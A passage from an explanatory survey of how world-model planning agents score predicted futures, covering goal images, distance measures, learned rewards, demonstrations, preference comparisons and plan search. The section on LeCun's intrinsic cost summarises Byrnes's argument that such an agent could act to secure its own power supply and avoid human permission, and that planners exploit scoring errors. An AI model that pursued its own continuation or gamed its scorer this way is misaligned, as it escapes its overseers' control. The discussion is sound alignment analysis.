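| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

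With so few trials, small differences such as 70% versus 75% mean little, but the differences for the cup are large. The weakest result is for grasping a box, which requires the fingers to open wide enough to fit around it.

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took 4 minutes. V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many candidates in each round of search, so it took about 0.002 seconds per candidate, compared with about 0.3 seconds for Cosmos. Planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task therefore takes about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Part of the difference in success may come from V-JEPA 2-AC's larger search, but a larger search would hardly be practical with Cosmos, which already needs 4 minutes per action.

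For the pick-and-place tasks, the robot received three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished task. It pursued them in that order for 4, 10 and 4 steps. The designer had therefore already worked out part of the plan, as with the intermediate goals in the 3×3 grid. The planner needed these images because, in the timed comparison, it looked only one action ahead. It could only take actions that immediately made the scene more like the current goal image, and reaching for a cup doesn't necessarily do that when the goal image shows the cup somewhere else.

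Looking further ahead would reduce the need for sub-goals, but Assran and colleagues note that prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The system was also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers manually tried several positions before choosing one.

### Close in appearance, far in steps

If an agent can look only a few steps ahead, its score has to reflect whether those steps bring it nearer to the goal. Distance between representations often doesn't reflect this. For example, two positions on opposite sides of a wall can have similar representations even though the path between them is long.

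Suppose two rooms stand side by side, each three squares wide and five squares high. The wall between them has a doorway in the bottom row. The goal is in the top row of the right-hand room, against that wall. The agent is in the middle row of the left-hand room, against the same wall. It considers plans of two moves.

| Plan | Straight-line distance to the goal afterwards | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
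| Up twice, to the square across the wall from the goal | 1 | 9 |
| Down twice, to the square beside the doorway | 4.1 | 5 |

Straight-line distance favours going up, although this lengthens the path to the goal. Once the agent has gone up, every move that doesn't hit a wall increases the straight-line distance, so it stays there. From its starting square, the agent would have to look seven moves ahead to find a plan that scores better than standing opposite the goal. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 seven-move plans, and only one reaches the goal. An agent that scored squares by the number of steps remaining would need to look only one move ahead, because "down" leaves 6 steps and "up" leaves 8.

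Real representations have the same problem. You et al. studied LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together and scores plans by squared Euclidean distance. In their TwoRoom task, a dot has to move between two rooms through a doorway. LeWM succeeded in 91% of trials when the goal was 25 steps away in a recorded episode, but in only 27% when it was 75 steps away. In every failed trial, the dot got stuck in a region far from the goal.

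The distance was the main cause, rather than the prediction or the search. For one goal, the rank correlation between LeWM's distance and the length of the shortest path was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole space. Methods that use only each representation's nearest neighbours could still reconstruct the map of the rooms, so the representations did contain the dot's position. Planning with LeWM's distance still did worse than planning with a better distance when the search had four times as many candidates, or when the simulator replaced the learned predictor.

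In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found a similar pattern with a different encoder, trained on ordinary images. Their agent reached 21 of 25 goals in its own room but only 6 of 25 in the other room.

Researchers disagree about whether these representations ignore the wall. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares pairs of positions that are equally far apart in space and finds that squared distance in the representation is 4% smaller across the wall than within a room. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) finds the opposite in a single trained copy of LeWM, where positions across the wall are 1.79 times as far apart in the representation as positions within a room. The paper doesn't use this measurement to explain the agent's behaviour.

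Even a large separation across the wall might not help much. In the example, both two-move plans end in the left-hand room, so multiplying distances across the wall by 1.79 raises both scores, to 1.8 for going up and 7.4 for going down. The agent still goes up, though it now has to look six moves ahead instead of seven. To guide a short plan, the distance has to decrease along the route to the doorway.

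*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* gives the clearest comparison of possible scores. With goals 100 steps away, planning by squared distance in the representation succeeded 26% of the time. Decoding the agent's position from the representation and using straight-line distance raised this to 88%, and using a learned estimate of the time between two observations raised it to 98%. The time estimate correlated less strongly with distance in space than the decoded position did (0.82 against 0.99). But it was 16% to 29% higher for pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs in the same room, while straight-line distance doesn't account for the wall.

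### Distances that follow the route

One remedy changes how distance is measured without changing the encoder or the predictor. You et al. link each training observation to others with similar representations and use the length of the shortest path through these links as the score. Because each link joins similar observations, the path goes through the doorway instead of across the wall. For the most distant goals, success rose from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% for a two-jointed arm. It also rose by 16 and 15 percentage points on two tasks that involve moving objects, although many attempts still failed.

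Mylonas and Spyropoulos instead let the agent practise, starting near each goal, where the original distance works. A small added network learns to score later observations on a successful route better than earlier ones. The agent then uses the improved score to practise from further away. On 50 test cases, success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task, after 6,121 practice attempts, and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. The method needs a signal of success and a way to place the agent near the goal, but nobody has to measure progress.

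Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, change the encoder itself. They define a cost of 1 for every step on which the agent is not at the goal. The value V(s,g) of state s for goal g is then minus the total cost of getting there, with later steps discounted. They train the encoder so that minus the distance between two representations approximates this value:

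V(s,g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖.

For each recorded move from s to s′, the training procedure compares V(s,g) with −1 + γV(s′,g), the reward of −1 for the move plus the discounted value of s′. It weights the error heavily when the move turned out better than expected and only slightly when it turned out worse. The encoder can therefore learn how quickly a competent agent could reach the goal, even from recordings of random movements.

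They also tried a quasi-distance, which can differ depending on direction. This suits tasks with moves that are easier to make than to reverse, such as stepping off a ledge. The table shows the share of plans that succeeded and, for comparison, includes the strongest method trained only on prediction.

| | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Unfamiliar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
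| Value, ordinary distance | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Value, quasi-distance | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Only the quasi-distance improved every result, since the ordinary distance did worse than prediction alone in the mazes. The quasi-distance helped even where the true value is the same in both directions, which suggests that it also made the network easier to train.

The method is least reliable for distant goals. With a discount factor of 0.9, being 5 steps away instead of 6 changes the value by 0.59, but being 50 away instead of 51 changes it by only 0.005, which a small error in the network can hide. Destrade and colleagues also warn of bias in environments with an element of chance. Because training gives more weight to good results, the method can credit actions for results that were due to luck, much as uncorrected control as inference did with the gamble.

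(Other planners learn a value function from rewards and use it as the score. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that with such a function most search methods nearly solved TwoRoom at a horizon of 25 steps, although they differed greatly in how they searched.)

### Learning distance from the clock

*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) uses time as a direct measure of progress. It adds a small network to LeWM that estimates, from the representations of two observations, how many steps it takes to get from the first to the second. If the observations are frames i and j of the same recording, the training target is j − i. For observations from different recordings, training keeps the estimate above a minimum so that unrelated scenes don't appear close. Like a quasi-distance, the estimate depends on the order of the two observations.

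The number of steps between two frames is an upper limit on the length of the shortest route between them. If the agent in the recording took 20 steps to cover a distance it could have covered in 5, the training label is 20. The method therefore relies on reasonably direct demonstrations.

Bai and Xiong ran tests on four tasks and used the time estimate as the score in two of them. This raised success from 97.4% to 100% in a two-room task and from 96% to 97% with the two-jointed arm. LeWM was already close to the maximum in both, so these tests could show little benefit. In the other two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube, they went back to scoring by Euclidean distance and used the time estimates only to train the representation. Success rose from 68% to 82.2% with the cube and from 83.6% to 86% with the block, though the increase with the block was smaller than the variation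 between runs.

The reason for switching to the time estimate was that, on the block-pushing task, it matched the order of events better than Euclidean distance did (rank correlation 0.91 against 0.79). But the agent succeeded only 69% of the time with it, compared with 86% for Euclidean distance from the same trained encoder. Nearly all the failures happened after the agent had touched the block and had to adjust its position and angle precisely. Switching from the time estimate to Euclidean distance near contact raised the success rate to 77.6%, still worse than using Euclidean distance throughout.

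A score that tracks overall progress well can be too coarse to guide the last few centimetres, while a distance that works at that scale can mislead an agent when a wall separates it from the goal. The designer has to know which kind of task the agent faces, and a task such as carrying a block through a doorway could require both kinds of score.

### Decoding the final state

Two scenes can have similar representations although the object is at a different angle. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, add a second check for this. Their method, LEAP, trains a decoder to read a numerical description of the scene, such as positions and angles, from LeWM's representation. The planner then minimises

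squared distance between representations + 10 × error in the decoded description,

with the second term averaged over the last two predicted steps. A plan has to do well on both terms to get a low total.

Across four tasks with 100 trials each, LEAP succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 77.5% for LeWM's usual planner. Most of this improvement probably came from changes other than the decoded description. LEAP also replaces the search method and starts the search from a plan proposed by a network trained on demonstrations. In a separate set of 50 trials per task, the usual planner succeeded 77% of the time, LEAP without the description 91%, and the full version 96.5%, so the description accounts for 5.5 of the 19.5 percentage points gained. The description by itself succeeded in only 52% of trials.

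The weight of 10 also mattered. With a weight of 1 or 3, average success fell below 91%, because the two terms conflicted when planning for the two-jointed arm. Pham and Bera chose the weight using the same 50-trial tests, then confirmed the overall result with new starting positions.

LEAP also makes a goal image less convenient to use, because the designer has to supply a numerical description of the goal as well as the picture, and needs recordings with such descriptions to train the decoder. A designer who has these could write preferences over positions and angles directly.

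### What a goal image leaves out

A better distance measure can help an agent reach the pictured scene, but many instructions don't describe a final scene. For example, a robot may have to move a cup of water without tilting it. V-JEPA 2-AC scores only the last predicted representation, so a plan that tilts the cup gets the same score as one that keeps it level if both end with the same view. A sequence of goal images can specify points along the way, but the instruction not to tilt the cup also applies between those points.

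In *VJEPA*, Huang (2026) proposes expressing such requirements as a separate probability distribution and multiplying it by the distribution of predicted futures. A future then needs to be both likely and acceptable. The designer could change the requirements without retraining the predictor. The paper's only experiment uses a toy system to test whether the model can ignore a noisy distraction, so it doesn't show whether a robot could plan under constraints this way.

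A picture also contains more than the designer wants to specify. A photograph of a cup on a shelf includes the posture of the arm, the other cups and perhaps a person in the background. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that every patch of the image contributes to their distance, which is a sum of squared differences. If the cup covers 4 of 256 patches, and moving it changes each by 5 units, it contributes 4 × 5² = 100. A difference of 1 unit in each of the other 252 patches contributes 252, more than the cup does. An encoder may learn to ignore lighting, but it has no way to determine whether the designer cares about the other cups. The designer may also accept several outcomes, such as the cup on any shelf, but one picture shows only one.

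A goal image also doesn't specify how to compare imperfect outcomes. Suppose one plan leaves the cup upright but 10 cm from its place, and another leaves it in the right place but on its side. A designer who writes Gaussian preferences by hand sets separate tolerances for position and angle, but with a goal image, how much each error counts depends on the encoder's training. The image doesn't show time, electricity use or wear on the robot, so the designer has to add separate penalties for them and decide how many units of distance each is worth.

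A predictor that gives a single answer and learns by minimising squared error, as LeWM does, tends to predict the average of the possible futures. Suppose an object is equally likely to stop 1 unit to the left or right of its target, and the representation is simply its position. The average prediction is exactly on target, at a distance of 0, although the object will certainly miss by 1. The goal is never farther from the average prediction than it is, on average, from the possible outcomes. The planner can therefore underestimate how badly an uncertain plan will turn out, but never overestimates it if the predicted average is correct. To calculate an expected score, the agent has to predict the outcomes separately and score each one before averaging.

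## Learning the score from rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

A goal image shows only one outcome, and the designer has to add everything it leaves out. An agent can instead learn its score from data, such as rewards it has received, behaviour it has watched, choices people have made between outcomes, or its own past observations. Mazzaglia and colleagues observe that rewards in reinforcement learning are part of the environment, so each environment needs its own, whereas an active-inference agent keeps its preferences from one environment to the next. A reinforcement-learning agent that has learned a score can also keep it across environments, and can apply it to futures it has only predicted.

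### Rewards and value functions

If rewards come from outside, like the owner's presses of a comfort button, a planner has to predict them for each future it imagines. Designers therefore train a reward predictor r̂ on recorded steps, each consisting of a state representation z, an action a and the reward r that followed. Training minimises the squared error

(r̂(z,a) − r)².

A planner that looks n steps ahead also has to estimate what comes after step n. This is the job of the value function V. For a recorded step from z to z′, training minimises

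(V(z) − [r + γV(z′)])²,

with the bracket held fixed as a target. The score of an imagined plan is then

r̂(z₀,a₀) + γ r̂(z₁,a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r̂(zₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ V(zₙ),

where z₀ represents the present and the world model predicts z₁ to zₙ.

The last term can reverse a decision. Suppose a "warm" reading adds 1 to the reward, an hour of heating subtracts 0.7, and the agent can see whether the room is warm. In a cold room, the expected reward for the first hour is 0.74 − 0.7 = 0.04 for heating and 0.10 for waiting. A planner that looks only one hour ahead waits, and the room stays cold forever. But a warm room tends to stay warm for a while without heating. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable values are 5.06 for a warm room and 4.50 for a cold one. Including these future values raises the score to about 4.5 for heating and 4.1 for waiting, so the agent heats.

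Three families of agents use this formula in different ways. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches a tree of possible moves and trains its model to predict only rewards, values and promising moves, not images. It matched the strongest earlier program at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) searches for the action sequence with the highest score, usually three steps ahead. Dreamer agents apply the formula to imagined futures during training and use the results to train a rule for acting without search. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings.

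With a short horizon, most of the score comes from the value function V. If the reward is the same at every step and γ is 0.99, the first three steps account for only 3% of the total. Planning three steps ahead then mostly means choosing which states to evaluate with V, and the agent depends on V being accurate for states it may rarely have visited.

Learned rewards can also go out of date. *Active inference* (2019) compares several agents on a 3×3 frozen lake with a goal on one square and a hole on another. A Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent, which kept counts of where it had found rewards, averaged 99.8 points out of 100 while the goal stayed put. When the goal and hole swapped places five times in 500 episodes, its average fell to 64.4, because new counts had to outweigh the old ones after each swap. The active-inference agent averaged 98.9. Its preferences were written by hand and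 its model included both possible arrangements, so one bad episode was enough to reveal a swap. The paper acknowledges that a reinforcement-learning agent with similar additions might do as well. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of knowing how rewards can change than for the benefit of active inference.

### Demonstrations

Sometimes nobody provides rewards, but the agent can watch someone who already does the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. In its maximum-entropy form, for a world in which actions have predictable results, it assumes

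P(trajectory) ∝ exp(R(trajectory)),

and chooses R to minimise the sum of −ln P over the demonstrated trajectories. This is the exponential link in reverse, since the data supply the probabilities and the method works out the rewards. If a driver takes the first of two routes nine times in ten, that route's reward is higher by ln 9, or 2.2. If the driver always takes it, the best-fitting difference is infinite, so the designer has to impose a limit. As with any preference distribution, the data also leave the overall level of the rewards open.

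Active-inference researchers fit a preference distribution instead. In *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020) needed only one demonstration. They used the Mountain Car task, in which a car's engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so the car must first back away from the summit to gather speed. The researchers drove the car to the top by hand, recorded the agent's estimate of the final hidden state, and centred a Gaussian preference on it with a width of 1.

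The Gaussian describes where the demonstration ended but not how the car got there. Because the agent measured its distance from the preferred state at every step, the penalty for backing away outweighed the gain from reaching the summit. In the version with a stationary start, the preference alone favoured driving straight at the hill. Çatal and colleagues got the agent to back up first by giving the ambiguity term ten times as much weight, so it chose that plan for its predictable observations and not because it led to the goal. They also found the Gaussian's width hard to choose. A narrow Gaussian makes the preference term outweigh the ambiguity term, while a wide one can attract the agent to neighbouring states from which it never reaches the goal.

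Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, make the preference depend on the current observation. They train a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from an expert to estimate p*(o′|o), the probability that the expert would observe o′ after o. A standard loss for such a network is the average of −ln p*(o′|o) over the recorded pairs. At the bottom of the hill, the network can assign a high probability to moving away from the summit because the expert did so.

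The reward for one step is

R = ln p*(o′|o) + ln [q(s′|o′)/p(s′|s,a)].

The average of the second term is the expected information gain. Shin and colleagues show that the expected free energy of a state equals the smallest achievable expected value of the sum of −R and the next state's expected free energy. This recursion defines a value function with the sign reversed, so standard reinforcement-learning methods can learn the expected free energy.

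Shin and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, on CartPole, a balancing task, and on Acrobot, a swinging task. On Mountain Car, an agent with a fixed preference for the goal hardly learned, while the agent with the expert's step-by-step preferences succeeded. The information term made little difference, and on CartPole it slowed early learning, which they attribute to the agent's still untrained world model.

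The learned preferences also did better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on Mountain Car and CartPole, although that method had to divide the state space into a grid. But behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well on Mountain Car and better on CartPole, without any practice in the environment. This gives little reason to learn a score when the agent faces the expert's own task. A score should be more useful when the agent's body or surroundings differ from the expert's, so that the same actions lead to different results, but these experiments didn't test that.

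Shin and colleagues say that their approach frees inverse reinforcement learning from having many possible answers, but it produces a single answer only by assuming that an expert wants whatever the expert observes often. Suppose an expert with a weak heater achieves "warm" readings 80% of the time. A preference distribution fitted to these readings has p*(warm) = 0.8. Given the heater with two settings, a matching agent would reproduce the old heater's faults, but an agent that maximises expected score would not.

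Demonstrators may also still be learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the demonstrator already acts almost optimally. Suppose a driver tries two routes equally often for ten trips, then takes the better one on nine of the next ten. Fitting all 20 trips gives an estimated reward difference of ln(14/6), or 0.85, while fitting only the last ten gives ln(9), or 2.2. The early trips reflect the driver's lack of knowledge, but the standard method treats them as evidence of a weak preference.

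Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. The first has an average shortfall from the best fixed way of acting that shrinks towards zero. The second gradually approaches a rule that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. For each, they prove either that some methods of inferring the reward have guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible.

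### Comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to demonstrate a good one or rate it with a number. The usual model of such choices is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

Only the difference in score matters. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring outcome, 2 means 88%, and 3 means 95%. The data are pairs of outcomes with the person's choice, and training minimises

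−ln P(chosen outcome preferred to the other).

If the learned score for A is 1 higher than for B, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when a person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. Training therefore widens score gaps that agree with people's choices and narrows or reverses the others.

The resulting number measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Suppose people prefer a dry room to a damp one 95% of the time and a damp room to a burning one 99.9% of the time. The model scores "dry" 2.9 above "damp", and "damp" 6.9 above "burning". An agent that maximises expected score would then accept up to a 30% chance of fire to turn a damp room into a dry one. The ranking is correct, but a planner that averages over uncertain futures also needs the gaps between scores to be the right size. The designer has to ask people about risks to find out how they weigh a fire against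 damp.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Each answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, so a robot that can ask its owner only a few questions should choose them well. The question whose answer is hardest to predict isn't necessarily the best. Suppose the robot puts half its belief on rewards that imply the owner will choose A with probability 0.9, and half on rewards that imply 0.1. The answer then gives 0.368 nats of information about the reward, as much as the cue that pointed to one of the two boxes. If every plausible reward implies even odds, the answer is just as unpredictable but gives no information about the reward.

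*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies what a robot should ask after someone has given it imperfect demonstrations. A person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may avoid a laptop but forget to keep the mug away from people. The robot might then conclude that distance from people doesn't matter. In the paper's model, the score of a path is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop and how upright the mug stays, and the robot has to learn the weights.

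The robot first applies a diagnostic method from earlier work, which uses variation in the demonstrations to find neglected features and a language model to find irrelevant ones. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes the weights of irrelevant ones are close to zero. It then asks the question with the largest expected information gain about the weights. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the question will usually compare paths that differ in them.

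The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on. Merker and colleagues represent attention by changing the score in the Bradley–Terry formula to

Σ β_l w_l φ_l(path),

where φ_l is feature l, w_l is its weight, and β_l measures the person's attention to it. If β_l is 0, the person answers as if the feature didn't exist.

In simulations of two kitchen and desk scenes, the robot used its learned weights to pick 20 paths, and Merker and colleagues scored the paths by the true weights. Correcting the robot's initial belief raised the score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with using the demonstrations unchanged. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence, since correcting only the weights of irrelevant features helped less.

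In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, directing the person's attention improved performance for the first few questions, but performance then declined. The answers taught the robot about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. The model also limits the sum of the squared weights to 1, so if distance from people has a weight of 0.9, no other feature can have a weight above 0.44. As the robot learned to avoid people, it could lose some of what it had learned about the laptop.

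In a study with 12 participants, the corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer, but they didn't rank that version significantly higher. Some disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several. The study supports this way of asking questions, but it doesn't show that the robot can identify the gaps in a person's own teaching, because Merker and colleagues gave the participants four objectives and told the robot which feature was underspecified.

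A robot can't safely act out every path that people might be asked to compare, so the participants watched simulations. Some of the paths have to be bad, because otherwise the comparisons can't establish how low a bad outcome should score. Merker and colleagues cite work by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy which found that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour overrate behaviour that people reject.

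### Vision-language models as judges

A model trained on pictures and text can act as the judge in place of a person. The designer writes an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf without spilling", and the judge evaluates the frames that the world model predicts. One kind of judge encodes a frame and a sentence as lists of numbers and returns their similarity. Another answers a yes-or-no question about the frames, and the planner uses the probability of "yes" as the score. A third compares two predicted futures, and the designer can fit a Bradley–Terry score to its choices. The designer needn't collect new data for any of these judges, because their developers have already trained them, usually to match captions to images or to predict text.

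In *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), Wu, Tian and colleagues use a world model to predict the outcomes of several candidate plans for a robot arm. A vision-language model, adapted to read the world model's internal representations, then describes each outcome in words and picks the plan that suits the task. Because the world model predicts the outcomes, the vision-language model doesn't have to work out what a sequence of motor commands will do, a task its training on pictures and text hardly prepares it for.

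How a planner can use such a judge depends on the judge's speed. V-JEPA 2-AC compared about 8,000 candidates before every action. At one second per candidate, a judge would need more than two hours per action. Two more practical options are to have a faster method propose a handful of plans for the judge to choose among, or to train a small network to imitate the judge.

The judge also scores only the frames that the world model predicts, so if those frames omit the spill, even an accurate judge will approve the plan. A judge that matches frames to sentences may give almost the same score to a cup in the middle of the shelf and one about to fall off the edge, because "the cup is on the shelf" is true of both.

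### Familiar outcomes

An agent can also form preferences without rewards or a teacher. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, describe a method called Pepper, which adds to the preference for an outcome each time the agent encounters it. The agent keeps a count c(o) for each outcome, starting at 1. At the end of an episode, it adds a learning rate α for each time the outcome occurred. On average,

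p*(o) = c(o) / Σ c.

The agent uses a Bayesian update to estimate how often each outcome occurs, then treats the estimate as a preference. There is no separate loss to minimise. If it has seen grey 20 times, red three times and green once, and α is 1, its preferences are 0.78, 0.15 and 0.07. It then favours plans that lead to grey, so it sees more grey and prefers it more strongly.

Sajid and colleagues first trained a world model and then let the agents' preferences develop. In a frozen lake whose layout never changed, the agents settled into a small area. When the layout changed at intermediate rates, they kept exploring, because they met new states and their preferences stayed uncertain. When it changed at every step, their behavior was repetitive again, and they headed for one of two locations regardless of the map.

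They also placed agents in a simulated room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles that changed from time to time. These agents developed a strong preference for looking at grey walls. An agent that started beside a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues explain that grey walls were common, that there were few different states to see, and that the agents could predict them well.

The obvious objection is that such an agent comes to prefer whatever it happened to encounter. In the 3×3 lake of *Active inference*, an agent without preferences ended up in the hole about as often as at the goal. Counts from those episodes would make the hole about as attractive as the goal, and a few unlucky early episodes could make it more attractive. The reply to the dark-room problem was that animals have preferences that make darkness surprising. That reply doesn't work for Pepper, because an agent that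 spends long enough in a dark room will come to prefer it.

Familiarity is a better guide for an animal than for a robot, because an animal that is still alive has mostly encountered conditions it can survive. People could give a robot similar protection by carefully arranging its early experience, but they would then be choosing its preferences indirectly. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who uses the method gives up the only clear way to control the agent. They advise against using it where control matters, as in self-driving cars, unless people first establish precise preferences under supervision.

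### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which proposed the joint-embedding architecture, deals with drifting preferences by keeping part of the score permanently fixed. An "intrinsic cost" module assigns a single number to a present or predicted state, high for something like pain or hunger and low for something like pleasure. Neither learning nor outside interference can change the module. LeCun says this is meant to prevent behaviour from collapsing or drifting in a bad direction.

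The second part is a trainable critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow a state. A plan's total cost is the intrinsic cost of its predicted states plus the critic's estimate of what comes later. This is the n-step formula with costs instead of rewards, a fixed function instead of the reward predictor, and the critic instead of V. A robot that has run out of power once could learn to avoid places far from a charger, even though its intrinsic cost rises only when the battery is empty.

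LeCun suggests many factors for the intrinsic cost. It might be low when a legged robot stands up, or when any robot has a full battery, encounters something new, or is near happy people. Heat, excessive force and human pain would raise it. He gives no formula for detecting human happiness or for weighing it against a full battery.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steve Byrnes argues that filling this gap is a hard, unsolved technical problem. He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. A capable agent that scores an empty battery as undesirable could foresee that people might refuse to recharge it, which would give it a reason to secure its own power supply, by persuasion or by getting into a position where it needs no permission. Avoiding pain and seeking novelty would give it similar reasons. Removing these drives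 wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and even an agent that only wants to design a better solar cell has a use for resources and for staying switched on.

The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to build them. LeCun doesn't describe a method, so Byrnes guesses at one. People would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is with people, whether it is interacting with them, and whether they are joyful, praising it or in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers would then freeze the network and use it as part of the intrinsic cost. A scene of people strapped to beds, drugged into delirium and thanking the robot could then score very well on every question.

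In this design, the frozen network has to score scenes unlike those that people labelled, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the agent has tried. Planning makes both tasks harder because the planner searches for whatever scores well, including plans that score well only because a network is wrong.

Byrnes also anticipates the defence that every component of a vision paper is sketchy. He answers that researchers should work out the cost first, because if they complete everything else and the cost proves difficult or impossible to specify, they will know how to build a capable agent but not how to make it care about people.

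His claim that details are missing is easy to confirm, because LeCun lists drives for the intrinsic cost but doesn't explain how to compute them. The predictions about power-seeking depend on how capable the agent is. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can't predict that its owner might one day withhold electricity, but LeCun proposes machines that can reason over much longer periods.

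A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the intrinsic cost takes as input the latent variables of the perception module and the world model, which are the agent's internal description of the situation, rather than raw sensory data. LeCun's text supports this: it defines the module's input as the current state from perception or a future state from the world model. A cost that detects "people are happy" from such a description might be less vulnerable to an odd image than one that detects it from pixels.

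Byrnes replied that he had considered this reading and that both problems remain, though the frozen network might handle new situations better. Labelling could become harder, because the latent variables also encode how the agent is thinking about what it sees. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the cost should be low when the agent is representing the comfort and high when it is representing the distress, and labellers can't easily tell which it is representing. He also asked how a cost that never changes can read variables that change as the world model learns. If further training changes what a variable represents, the frozen cost will still apply the old meaning.

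Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the latent variables into text, and updating the world model and the cost function together, slowly and under human control. The highest levels might change little over any five-year period. A simpler way to keep the variables stable is to freeze the encoder before training the predictor, as was done for V-JEPA 2-AC. The encoder's outputs then keep their meaning, so a fixed cost function could safely rely on them. But if the frozen encoder cannot represent distress, no cost function computed only from its outputs can take distress into account.

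## From scores to actions

Whether a designer writes the scoring function or a network learns it, the function rates one predicted future at a time. The agent still has to decide which plans to predict outcomes for and then pick one action.

### The number of plans

The simplest method is to list every possible plan and score each one. With four actions per step, there are 4⁴ = 256 four-step plans, which is how many the agents on the 3×3 grid compared. At a millisecond per plan, scoring them all takes a quarter of a second. There are about a million ten-step plans, which take 17 minutes to score, and about a trillion twenty-step plans, which take 35 years. A robot arm with continuous actions has infinitely many plans even for one step.

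The agent can save time by dropping bad plans early. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes an "Occam window", in which the agent stops evaluating a plan once its expected free energy, G, rises well above that of the best plan. If the agent adds up risk and ambiguity step by step, this rule can't discard the best plan, because neither term is ever negative, so a plan's total never falls. People may use a cruder rule and abandon a plan as soon as it leads to a large loss. This is riskier, because a plan with a bad first step can still have the best total.

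Da Costa and colleagues accept that pruning is not enough for long horizons and suggest planning at several levels. Suppose an agent divides twenty moves into five stages of four and picks one of four sub-goals for each stage. It compares 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of sub-goals, then 256 sequences of moves within each stage, for a total of 2,304 instead of about a trillion. But at the upper level, the agent has to predict how each stage will end without working out the moves.

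### Choosing among scored plans

An agent with a list of scored plans can take the first action of the best one. Active-inference agents more often turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

P(plan) = exp(−κG(plan)) / Σ exp(−κG),

where the sum runs over all plans and κ is a positive number. A large κ puts nearly all the probability on the best plan, and a small one spreads it out. Van Oostrum and colleagues draw a plan at random from this distribution, with κ = 1, and carry out its first action. Da Costa and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action and take the action with the highest total. (Some versions also include a habit term, which favours certain plans regardless of their predicted results.)

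These rules can disagree. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork. The left corridor leads to a junction where turning left reaches the recipient and turning right reaches a locked gate. The right corridor leads to a junction where both turns reach the recipient by a slightly longer route.

| Plan | G | Probability, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Left, then right | 4.0 | 0.02 |
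| Right, then left | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Right, then right | 1.5 | 0.27 |

The best plan starts with "left", but the plans that start with "right" have a total probability of 0.54, against 0.46 for "left". An agent that adds up the probabilities for each first action therefore goes right, while one that samples a plan goes right 54% of the time. Once κ exceeds 1.35, the two plans that start with "left" have the higher total, so the agent that adds up probabilities also goes left.

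If the robot can choose freely at the junction, it should take the left corridor. It will never turn towards the locked gate, so the gate shouldn't count against that corridor. Adding up the scores makes more sense if the robot might make mistakes that its model leaves out. If it takes the wrong turn at the junction more than one time in six, the right corridor is better on average. Allowing for mistakes in this way also helped the agents on the 3×3 grid, whose best-scoring plans sometimes failed.

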